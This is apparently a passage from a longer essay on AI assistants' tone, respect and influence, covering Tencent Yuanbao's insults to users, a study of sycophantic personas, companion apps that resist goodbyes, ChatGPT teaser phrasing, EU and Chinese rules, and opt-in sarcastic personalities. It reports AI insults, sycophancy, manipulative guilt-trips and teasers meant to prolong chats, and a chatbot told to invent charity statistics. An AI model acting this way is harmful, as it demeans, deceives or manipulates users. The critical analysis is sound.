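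This is a good reason to care about insults from machines, but it doesn't show that the user has been disrespected. Someone who mishears "nice hat" as an insult feels real distress, but nobody has disrespected them. If feeling disrespected were enough, a polite and accurate correction would become disrespectful whenever somebody resented it. A developer who accepted that rule could never let an assistant correct users who resent being told they are wrong.

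The argument therefore shows, at most, that the assistant is the wrong party to blame for an insult. The insult may still hurt the user, and the people who designed or deployed the assistant may have disrespected the user.

### Yuanbao's insults

In two incidents in early 2026, the AI assistant Yuanbao produced insults that nobody seems to have designed. Yuanbao is made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, which has built it into its messaging app WeChat. Tens of millions of people use the assistant every day.

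In January, a user called Jianghan wrote on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted them when they asked it to debug and change some code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* reports that Yuanbao told the user to "get lost", dismissed a request as "dumb" and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" Jianghan said that this happened twice within two hours and that the requests contained nothing prohibited or sensitive, and posted screenshots and a screen recording. TechNode reported that several users had shared such material, and that Yuanbao had also used the word "jerk".

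Tencent commented on the post the next day, apologizing for the "bad experience" and blaming "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Some people online suspected that an employee rather than the model had written the replies, but Tencent said its logs contained no sign of this. It also said that the user had done nothing to cause the problem, and promised an investigation and improvements to prevent similar incidents.

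In February, TechNode reported another case. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image on Chinese New Year's Eve and tried several times to adjust it. Yuanbao then replaced the greeting with an obscene phrase about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal output during conversations with several exchanges, apologized again, and said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

None of the reported replies seems to have been a tease or a roast. "Get lost" contains no exaggeration or other sign of play, and nothing in the reports suggests that the users had asked for a rude character. Calling a request dumb insults the request, while "jerk" insults the person, and "get lost" resembles the withdrawal that Bell associates with contempt. The New Year insult could have been worse than the others in one respect, because people make such images to send to their families, and someone who didn't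 check the result could have sent the insult to the person it named.

Tencent described the failure but said little about its cause. It called the failure "low-probability", but a rare failure can still affect many users of such a popular product. If ten million people each had one conversation a day, and one conversation in a million went wrong like this, Yuanbao would insult ten people a day. Tencent doesn't appear to have published the actual rate.

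"Multi-turn interactions" is slightly more informative, since both cases involved someone who kept asking for changes. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often lose patience after many corrections, so a model might produce an impatient reply in the same situation. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why most long conversations about code stay polite.

The suspicion about a hidden employee also suggests that intention matters to people even when a machine offends them. The words would have been the same whoever wrote them, but people wanted to know whether a person had meant them, and Tencent thought the question worth answering.

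As far as outsiders can tell, the January insults don't reflect a low opinion of users at Tencent. The February incident raises more doubt about whether Tencent took enough care, because it already knew of the problem and had promised to prevent it. One more case doesn't prove negligence, though, since developers can't easily eliminate such rare errors.

The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the January case as psychological harm. But an AI system wrote that assessment, so it is poor evidence of how anyone felt.

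### When accuracy feels like disrespect

Yuanbao's users had an obvious reason to complain. Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November, that an assistant can also lose people's approval by following instructions to be accurate and respectful.

All four personas in the study used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona was told to correct mistakes directly, hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it, skip unnecessary praise, and be "direct and respectful, not combative". The soft-sycophantic persona was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told to agree even when it had doubts. The baseline had no persona instructions.

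Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. On ordinary knowledge questions, they were 53% or 54% accurate. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the hard-sycophantic persona 9%.

In the first experiment with people, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the personas. After every discussion, they rated statements including "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully" on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, another 198 people each wrote two e-mails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They got feedback from a persona and then revised the e-mails themselves.

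| Persona | Right answers under pressure | Respect rating, compared with objective | Discussions that changed an opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Words added to an e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | | 36% | 14% | 15 |
| Baseline | 60% | 0.78 higher | 38% | 4% | 9 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 45% | 0.71 higher | 36% | 7% | 7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | 0.81 higher | 39% | 10% | 9 |

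The gap in respect between the objective persona and the baseline is large for a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.03. Participants were also less satisfied with the objective persona (by 0.64) and trusted it less (by 0.52) than the baseline. But it still averaged 3.66 for respect, above the midpoint, so on average participants rated it as less respectful than the others, not as disrespectful.

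People's behavior varied much less. They changed their opinions about equally often whichever persona they talked to, and those with the objective persona didn't end the conversation early. People with the objective persona were more likely than those with the baseline to end up less sure of their opinion, although the evidence for an overall difference was borderline after correction for the number of tests. In the writing experiment, people with the objective persona added more words than those with the soft-sycophantic one, but the AI model that graded their final e-mails rated them no better or worse.

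A company that relied on users' ratings would probably drop the objective persona, although that persona resisted pressure best and did not measurably harm users' writing. Adding flattery would not improve the ratings either, since neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. This may be because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one test, the baseline agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona.

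The objective persona disagreed more, but its instructions also made it brisker and less generous with praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two, so it isn't clear what participants disliked. If it was the briskness, a developer could keep the corrections and deliver them more warmly, but warmer wording might not help much if people disliked being contradicted.

The rating is also ambiguous. Someone who reads that their case for banning plastics is flawed may give a low score because the assistant judged the case to be weak or because it was dismissive of them. Darwall would call the first a lack of appraisal respect and the second a lack of recognition respect, and only the second wrongs anybody. The study also doesn't show that people prefer to be misled, because the accuracy tests used other questions and participants never had to choose between a pleasant wrong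 answer and an unwelcome right one.

### Complaints that ChatGPT talks down to people

Some users complained in 2026 that ChatGPT had become condescending. This complaint differs from the one about the objective persona, because an assistant can be warm and encouraging and still talk down to people.

A sincere complaint is good evidence that someone felt patronized, but weaker evidence that the assistant changed. The user may have started asking about subjects they know better, or noticed an old habit of the assistant's only after other people pointed it out. Counting complaints doesn't solve this, because people who feel patronized have more reason to post than people who found the same reassurance helpful. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations took place.

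In a fair test, people would rate the older and newer versions' replies to the same questions without knowing which version produced each reply. The raters should be people who wanted the answers, because whether a reply is condescending depends on what the reader already knows, and an outsider can't easily judge that from the text.

The assistant faces the same difficulty. A pastry chef and a nervous beginner can type the same question about an egg, and an explanation that insults the chef may be what the beginner needs. Reassurance carries a similar risk. "It's completely normal to find this stressful" may comfort someone who is upset, but to a calm person it implies that they seem unable to cope with a simple task.

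Naveed and Fain's experiment offers some evidence that warmth alone doesn't usually sound condescending, because participants rated both validating personas highly for respect. But those participants were exchanging opinions rather than having a timer explained to them, and the average ratings could hide a minority who found the validation unbearable. The complaint also isn't limited to ChatGPT, since people in Alberts's 2023 research were already objecting to "mothering" interfaces.

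OpenAI has a written rule against condescension and has updated ChatGPT's tone, but the assistant still has to guess how much a particular user knows. It can avoid some of the guessing by answering first and offering the explanation separately: "They cooked too long. I can explain what causes the green color if you're curious." The beginner can then ask for the explanation without the chef having to read it.

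## Influence: compliance, persuasion and manipulation

An assistant that writes "I can explain what causes the green color if you're curious" tells the user what information is available and lets them decide whether they want it. If it instead writes "There's one thing about green eggs that most cooks never find out," it sounds just as friendly, but it is holding back the explanation to make the user ask for it.

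People can enjoy an assistant's manner without changing their behavior. In bargaining experiments between people, negotiators have won concessions by joking. The most relevant experiments on assistants tested warmth instead of humor, and found that warmth had small or inconsistent effects on decisions. The clearest changes in behavior come from chatbots that object when users say goodbye.

### A joke in a negotiation

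In 1981, the psychologists Karen O'Quin and Joel Aronoff had people bargain over the price of a painting with a seller who was secretly working for the experimenters. Sometimes the seller made a final offer and promised to throw in a pet frog. According to *Practical Humor*, a chapter of the textbook *Humor 101*, buyers who heard this joke agreed to pay more than those who didn't.

The frog gave the buyers no new information about the painting, so they were complying rather than responding to a better argument. The chapter suggests that the joke made the remaining gap seem small enough for a frog to close, and let buyers give way without losing face. It may also have relaxed them. The same joke would probably work less well from an assistant if its effect depended on saving face, because few people mind looking weak in front of a program, but it could work about as well if relaxation was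 enough. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an assistant.

In a later experiment, closer to a text chat, Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) found that e-mail negotiations that began with some humor ended in more equal deals, so the humor apparently didn't benefit only the person who used it. People also trusted each other more and were happier with the outcome.

### Why a funny argument may not persuade

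Getting someone to pay a little more is easier than changing their mind. Advertisers have used jokes for decades, but a 1992 review found that humor helped in some studies, hurt in others and made no difference in others still.

*Practical Humor* explains the mixed results with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people weigh the arguments if they care about a question and can think it through. Otherwise, they rely on cues such as whether the speaker is likable or seems to be an expert. A joke mostly helps with people who rely on cues, because it improves their mood and makes the speaker more likable. It does little for a detailed argument and may distract from it.

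Mackie and Worth (1989) tested how mood affects persuasion by showing people either a comedy clip from *Saturday Night Live* or part of a documentary. Participants then had about a minute to read a message on gun control that opposed their view. Its arguments were either strong or weak, and its author was supposedly either a legal scholar or a first-year student. People in a good mood paid less attention to the quality of the arguments and more to who made them.

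That could be a problem with assistants, which tend to sound like experts on everything. A user who has just laughed at a joke about eggs might read the next paragraph less critically. But one joke in a chat is a much weaker treatment than a comedy clip, and a user who needs the right answer has a reason to concentrate that the participants lacked.

A joke can also influence people without being part of any argument. Strick and colleagues (2009) made an online magazine that showed products such as pens and energy drinks next to either funny cartoons or dull drawings. People liked the products next to the cartoons more and said they would rather have those as a prize, even though the cartoons had nothing to do with the products. An assistant could similarly make a product more appealing by telling a joke when recommending it, and the user might never realize that the joke had influenced them.

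Humor can also work against an argument. *All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) studied funny messages about serious social issues. People mentally argued less with these messages, which should have made them more persuasive, but also discounted them as jokes rather than reasons to change their opinion. Nabi and colleagues suggested that the discounting might fade over time while the argument stays in memory. If so, an assistant's joke about a political question might have more effect a week later than at the end of the chat, when most experiments measure it.

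### What warm assistants get people to do

Three experiments from 2026 measured people's decisions after they interacted with assistants that differed in manner. Two compared a warm assistant with a neutral one, and the third varied optimism, authority and style of reasoning. None of the assistants was instructed to joke.

In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom chatted for three minutes with "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each participant talked to one of eight versions of Alex, which was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

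Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. They were slightly higher for the pessimistic versions than for the optimistic ones, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = .05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. Other effects of the pessimistic versions were clearer. They left people in a worse mood, and people trusted them less (by 0.22 of a point) and thought them less competent (by 0.37).

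This is odd, because people who trusted Alex more also gave more. Each extra point of trust was associated with another €0.97, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. A gloomy Alex should therefore have raised less money. Perhaps its talk of loss and death made the cause seem urgent enough to make up for the lost trust, although people's empathy with the cause didn't differ measurably between the personalities. Trust also may not have caused the donations. People answered the questions about trust after the donation, so those who had just been generous may have wanted to think well of Alex.

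Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language could exploit people's emotions to make them comply. The warning is reasonable, but a borderline difference in virtual money is weak support for it. People also didn't always perceive the intended personalities. In a separate check with 193 people, fewer than a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive Alex recognized it as submissive.

In the flood-barrier experiment, where an assistant argued against experts, tone affected people's confidence in the experts but not their votes. On Yazan and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, the warm assistant lowered confidence by about 7 points less than the neutral one did, as did an assistant that fitted its explanations to the user's background. An assistant that did both lowered confidence by 3.6 points less than the neutral one, which was not a significant difference.

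After the chat, 54% to 60% of the people who initially supported the budget rejected it, but only 9.5% of those who initially opposed it approved it. The penalty for warmth was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Both had changed along with the tone, so it is hard to tell whether tone, length or readability mattered.

In *The Decision to Verify*, the same researchers (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that warmth helped a chatbot when it was wrong. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had one that opened with "Amazing question!", used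 emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version. The estimated effect on the log-odds of agreeing was 0.72, which means that warmth roughly doubled the odds:

e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. This is a large effect for some emojis and a compliment, but the evidence for it is only moderate (p = .03). The estimate for correct answers was almost as large (0.66) and just missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not especially when it is wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version did not get significantly fewer questions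 right. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. That depended mostly on the person: 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. A developer therefore can't assume that users will catch a friendly assistant's mistakes just because a search button is available. (Training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate, which would give users more mistakes to catch.)

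The two experiments on warmth may have conflicting results because the assistants had different tasks. In the flood-barrier task, the assistant was obviously arguing for one side, so its compliments could look like a persuasion tactic. The quiz chatbot only answered questions, so flattery would have served no obvious purpose. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Do people obey a rude machine?

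Very few experiments have tested whether rudeness from a machine makes people comply. In one, *"Is This All You Can Do? Harder!"* (2021), Rea, Schneider and Kanda had 24 people do squats in front of a robot trainer that encouraged them politely or impolitely. People exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite robot friendly, but sometimes unconvincing.

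The result probably depends on the setting. Many people expect a trainer to push them, and some pay for it, so an insult about their squats fits the role. Somebody who asks an assistant for help with a tax form hasn't agreed to that kind of treatment. Discouraging remarks from the game-playing robot Pepper mainly worsened people's moods, and there is only weak evidence that the remarks changed how people played. An experiment with 24 people also can't show whether they would return to the rude trainer the following week.

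### What makes influence manipulative

Influence isn't wrong in itself. An assistant that says "Don't microwave that egg, it can explode" is trying to change what the user does, and it gives a good reason. Manipulation works by getting around a person's judgment instead of informing it, but philosophers disagree about a more exact definition.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware of it. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the acceptable alternatives. The cartoons beside the energy drinks fit this definition well, because readers could see them but presumably didn't realize that the cartoons affected their choice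 of prize.

Guilt trips are a problem for this account. When a father says "Go and enjoy yourselves, I'll be fine here in the dark", his children may know exactly what he is doing, but most people would still call the remark manipulative. Michael Klenk offers a rival account in a paper whose title describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". On his view, a manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any good reasons. The father's remark counts as manipulation because he chose it for its effect, whether or not his children have a good reason to stay at home.

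Both accounts are easier to apply to the people behind an assistant than to the software, which may not have aims. Suppose a developer trains a model only to lengthen conversations, and the model starts to guilt-trip users though nobody scripted it to. On Klenk's account, the developer can still be faulted for selecting whatever kept conversations going and paying no attention to users' reasons.

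A joke can be innocent or manipulative depending on what it does in the conversation:

- **A joke that relaxes the user.** Someone nervous about cooking for guests asks how to make a soufflé, and the assistant gives the recipe and adds, "The eggs are more scared than you are." Neither account would object, since the joke hides nothing and the user may well think more clearly when calm. But suppose a company places such jokes just before an offer to upgrade, because its tests show that cheerful users check the price less often. The jokes now serve to weaken the user's judgment, and both accounts would condemn them.
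- **A joke that deflects a fair question.** A user asks whether the company earns a commission on the frying pan that the assistant has recommended. It replies, "I'd tell you, but the pan has a lawyer." If the user laughs and moves on without noticing that they never got an answer, the influence is hidden. If they do notice, it isn't hidden, but Klenk would still object if somebody designed the joke to avoid the question. The assistant could keep the joke and avoid the problem by answering first: "Yes, it does. The pan is trying to stay humble about it."
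- **A playful guilt trip.** A user says goodnight and the assistant replies, "Fine. I'll just sit here with the eggs." The exaggeration marks this as a tease, and a user who laughs and leaves has lost nothing. Because the appeal is so obvious, it probably isn't manipulation in the hidden sense. For Klenk, it matters whether the company included the line to amuse people or to keep them talking. A company can also use the playfulness as an excuse, by calling the line a joke while benefiting from the users who stay.

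When an assistant guilt-trips a user for saying goodnight, its reply to a second goodnight helps show whether it was being playful. It was probably only teasing if it answers "Sleep well", but if it keeps pleading, it is putting pressure on the user.

A chatbot's manner can also distract from a more serious problem. All eight versions of Alex were instructed to invent realistic statistics and stories about the charity. This was acceptable in an approved experiment about a charity that didn't exist, but a fundraiser who did it for a real charity would be deceiving donors, however respectful or cheerful the chatbot sounded.

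### When people notice a tactic

People have some defenses against influence. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that people spend their lives learning how others try to persuade them. They learn what salespeople say, what it is meant to achieve and how to respond. They also learn from friends, news reports and their own regretted purchases.

Recognizing a tactic changes how a user interprets it. "Great question!" is a compliment to a user who takes it as the assistant's opinion, but a user who sees it as a way to keep customers happy may start to wonder what the company wants. The compliment then counts against the assistant, and further compliments make the user more suspicious.

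Noticing a tactic doesn't always make people resist it. A customer may know that a waiter is being charming for a tip, enjoy it anyway and tip generously. In Friestad and Wright's model, people use what they know about persuasion to pursue their own goals, and sometimes the charm suits those goals.

A German participant trusted a machine less because its jokes seemed designed to win trust. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise from their warm flood-barrier assistant may similarly have signaled that it was trying to persuade people. They did not test this. The emojis may instead have made the assistant seem less competent, or the tailored explanations may have diluted its arguments.

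Repeating a tactic isn't always enough for users to spot it. The warm quiz chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" all six times, and people still agreed with it more when it was wrong. Users who see no motive for flattery may attribute it to good manners or to the way chatbots talk.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful for studying pressure because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three sets of conversations with chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, depending on the set. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

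They then tested six apps that offer an artificial friend, partner or character to talk to. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app and judged whether each one used an emotional tactic to keep the user there:

| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
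|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative responses, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other responses claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

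Software wrote the user's side of these conversations, although the abstract describes them as "1,200 real farewells". The companions' replies were real, so the audit shows what the apps could produce after a few minutes. It doesn't show how often actual users get such replies, since people who have talked to the same character for months may get quite different ones.

De Freitas and colleagues also say that some companies actively exploit users' goodbyes. Companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have a motive to do so, and Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras, produced no manipulative replies. But a single app is a weak basis for comparison. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a possessive reply may come from a user who wanted to write a jealous character. The company would then be responsible for allowing the reply, but not for designing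 it.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six scripted replies. After that, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes:

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Hostile reactions among those who wrote back |
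|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | Not analyzed |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 4% |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.59 | 33% |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 11% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 6% |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 21% |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation significantly longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement, but that ratio is large partly because people who got the ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

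Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt explained none of the effects, even for the reply that begged the user to stay, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a chatbot after 15 minutes. The finding about guilt is therefore weak evidence about people who have confided in the same companion for a year.

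The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. People seem to follow the etiquette of human goodbyes with a chatbot, which makes it awkward to leave while someone is still talking. Only 3.8% responded with humor or playfulness. Others pushed back, like the person who answered Jessie's begging with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

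The experiment has two weaknesses. First, participants were instructed to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave yet. Second, the comparison reply closed the conversation politely, while the tactics left it unfinished. A harmless reply that also left it unfinished, such as "Bye! Do you want that recipe before you go?", might have kept people nearly as long. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the extra time came from manipulation and how much from an unfinished conversation.

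In a final experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive language had the strongest effect. Friestad and Wright's model would predict this, because such language makes the tactic easy to recognize. The hint about one more thing kept people longest in the Jessie experiment and provoked the fewest hostile reactions. A company that watched only for complaints would tend to remove the obvious tactics and keep the most effective one.

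### Teasers in ChatGPT

General assistants can use the same kind of hook without posing as a friend. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) calls such phrases clickbait designed to keep people in the conversation for as long as possible. Its writer had already published instructions for switching them off, and noticed an improvement a day after the update. The improvement is one person's impression, and the claim about the phrases' purpose is an inference. OpenAI did not say why the model used these phrases, how common they were or how much the update reduced them.

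The phrases could have appeared without anyone planning them. A March 3 update was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversations, and a model that learns to avoid dead ends might start ending its answers with hooks, though this is only a guess. Training on human ratings could have the same effect if raters like offers of more help.

Jessie's "one more thing" and a line such as "You'll never believe what turns eggs green" both hint at something the user doesn't know and offer to reveal it. But Jessie's hint came after a goodbye and drew on the feeling that somebody wanted to talk, whereas a ChatGPT teaser comes at the end of an ordinary answer, and users can ignore it without seeming to hurt anyone's feelings. The result with Jessie therefore makes it plausible that teasers lengthen chats, but doesn't show by how much.

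"If you want…" is the hardest of OpenAI's examples to judge because it can begin a useful offer. A user who reads "If you want, I can convert this to grams" knows what they will get and can decide whether to reply. "If you want, I can tell you the one mistake that ruins most omelets" is a teaser, because the user has to reply to learn what the mistake is. If the mistake matters, the assistant should have included it in the answer. A developer who banned the phrase would lose the useful offers and might still get teasers in other words.

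### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
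3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

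Tone alone doesn't meet these conditions. A sarcastic answer about eggs may be unpleasant, but it doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide how to cook them. A teaser that prompts the user to send another message, or a guilt trip that keeps them for 80 seconds, is unlikely to cause significant harm. The case would be stronger against a companion that kept a depressed teenager awake night after night by threatening to fall apart. Under the Act's recitals, the company need not have intended the harm, but somebody would still have to show that the technique distorted the teenager's behavior and that the harm was serious.

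In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published more specific draft measures for services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating to interact with people emotionally. The draft forbids these services to harm users' dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. It also forbids them to lead users into unreasonable decisions through manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps".

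The draft also requires services that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way out and not obstruct users who want to leave. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly. A companion that replied "No, you're not going" would appear to break this rule, even if the user lost only a minute. Under the European ban, the same reply would be illegal only if it met all the conditions, including significant harm.

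The Chinese draft also comes closer to regulating tone, since verbal abuse is a manner of speaking. But it concerns abuse that harms the user, and a mild joke about their cooking wouldn't harm them. Yuanbao's "get lost" was certainly abusive, though the draft may not cover it, because Yuanbao was helping with code at the time and a coding assistant may not count as a service for emotional interaction. The draft would much more clearly cover a companion app that said the same thing to a lonely user.

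## Consent: chosen sarcasm and requested roasts

A companion app that abuses a lonely user is easy to condemn, but some people ask an assistant to insult them. They switch on a sarcastic personality, or upload a photo of a new haircut and request a roast, which is a run of exaggerated insults delivered as comedy. It seems odd to call this disrespect when they wanted it. The argument for letting users opt in goes roughly like this:

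1. The user asked for the mockery.
2. The user knows that it is play.
3. The user can stop it at any time.
4. It harms nobody else.
5. So the mockery disrespects nobody.

Respecting adults includes taking their choices seriously, so an assistant that refused to joke about the haircut for the user's own good would be condescending. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, also allows roasts that a user requests. But the premises hold better for some products than for others.

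### What a user of Cynical has asked for

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a personality called Cynic in August 2025. By November, when the company added three more personalities, The Independent was listing it as Cynical. OpenAI's help page describes the setting as sarcastic and dry, with a tone meant to be irreverent but not hostile. It "often teases" but gives direct, practical answers "when it matters". The setting seems to have remained available, since the help page still listed it in early September 2026 and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no removal between late September and October 30.

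The help page has nine sample replies in the Cynical style. One answers a user who asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. It calls the plan a "strange little Wimbledon fantasy" that would waste several months of the user's life. According to the reply, raccoons can open jars but probably lack the fine motor skills to swing a racket, and the animal would use the racket to break into the fridge.

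This teases an idea, and the user's question wasn't very serious. The exaggeration is obvious, and the actual answer (probably not) is in plain words. The explanation is weaker. The explanation in the Cynical reply is poor fine motor skills, but according to the sample for the Efficient personality, raccoons have dexterous paws and lack the arm length, shoulder rotation and strength for a useful swing. One pair of samples can't show that sarcasm makes answers worse, and a CNET reviewer who tried the original personalities, in *I tried out ChatGPT's new personalities and it mocked me*, found the content basically the same as with the default.

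In another sample, the user writes that somebody read their message an hour ago and asks if they are overthinking it. The Cynical reply compares the user's worries to a season's worth of plot twists. It then offers ordinary explanations, such as the other person being busy, and says the silence is not "a secret referendum on your worth as a human". The default personality's reply also says that brains fill silence with unhelpful theories, so the two replies are similarly reassuring, though the Cynical one is funnier. Most people would find it kind. But the user had asked about a text message, and the reply brought up their worth, which someone already worried about that might not find so funny.

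OpenAI chose these samples, so they are better evidence of what the company wants than of what users usually get. They still help show what a user agrees to by selecting Cynical. The user agrees to a manner before seeing any of the jokes. The choice also applies to every chat, including those already under way, so someone who picks Cynical for questions about raccoons also picks it for last month's conversation about a medical test, probably without thinking about it.

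Users can limit the kind of humor they have agreed to. A saved memory or an instruction in the chat, such as "don't joke about my weight", can override the personality. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. But users have to foresee which jokes will hurt them, and they often don't know until they hear one.

### Knowing that it is play

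A user who has chosen Cynical expects sarcasm but still has to work out which remarks are jokes. In a third sample reply, the assistant tells a user about to give a big presentation that nobody cares about their slides as much as they think. The remark could be a dig, sincere comfort or fair criticism of the slides.

The setting could also hide a fault. When Yuanbao told a user to get lost, the user knew at once that something had gone wrong, but a user who had chosen Cynical might assume the same reply was part of that personality.

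People who talk to companion characters know that the character is invented, but its remarks can still hurt them. *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (2024) examined users' posts about conflicts with their companions, including dismissive replies about a user's sexual orientation. The users didn't describe these conflicts as playful disagreements or as role-play they wanted. Such complaints can't show how common this hurt is, but they show that users can agree to a fiction without taking everything in it as a game.

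### A speaker that other people can hear

A ChatGPT user can turn off the Cynical personality in the settings menu or ask for a serious answer. Either should prevent further jokes but can't undo one that has already bothered them. Usually, only the user who chose the personality is exposed to its sarcasm. If they ask for an e-mail draft, ChatGPT will match the tone to the request and not necessarily to the personality, according to the help page. This should protect the recipient.

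In March 2026, Amazon gave its voice assistant Alexa+ a style called Sassy, the fourth after Brief, Chill and Sweet. Amazon builds each style from five dimensions, including directness (from diplomatic to blunt) and humor (from subtle wit to overt sarcasm). It promises "playful sarcasm" and the occasional censored swear word from Sassy, and tells customers "you asked for it". Amazon's overview of Alexa+ (2025), updated in July 2026, still includes the style.

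Amazon restricts Alexa's Sassy style to adults. It isn't available when Amazon Kids, the company's service for children, is enabled, and customers must pass an extra security check in the Alexa app. On an iPhone, this involved a Face ID scan after a warning about explicit language, according to BusinessGhana's *Alexa+ gets an adults only option*.

A face scan like this checks that the person holding the phone is its owner, but not who will later hear the assistant. The bar on children also works only if the household has set up Amazon Kids, and a couple with no children may have no reason to do that before their niece comes to stay.

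Choosing a sarcastic assistant also gives consent only for the person who chose it. Suppose a man turns on Sassy, and his visiting mother-in-law asks the speaker to time her eggs. If it makes a crack about her cooking, it does so without her consent. Amazon says that customers can return to the original Alexa by asking, so she could probably stop it. But she would have to know that the setting exists, and she would be changing it for the whole household, because Amazon ties the style to the device and not to the person speaking.

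Android Authority's *Alexa Plus just got an 'unfiltered' personality* (2026) points out that people can keep a polite Alexa in family rooms and a nasty one on their phones. This simple remedy solves most of the problem for households that use it.

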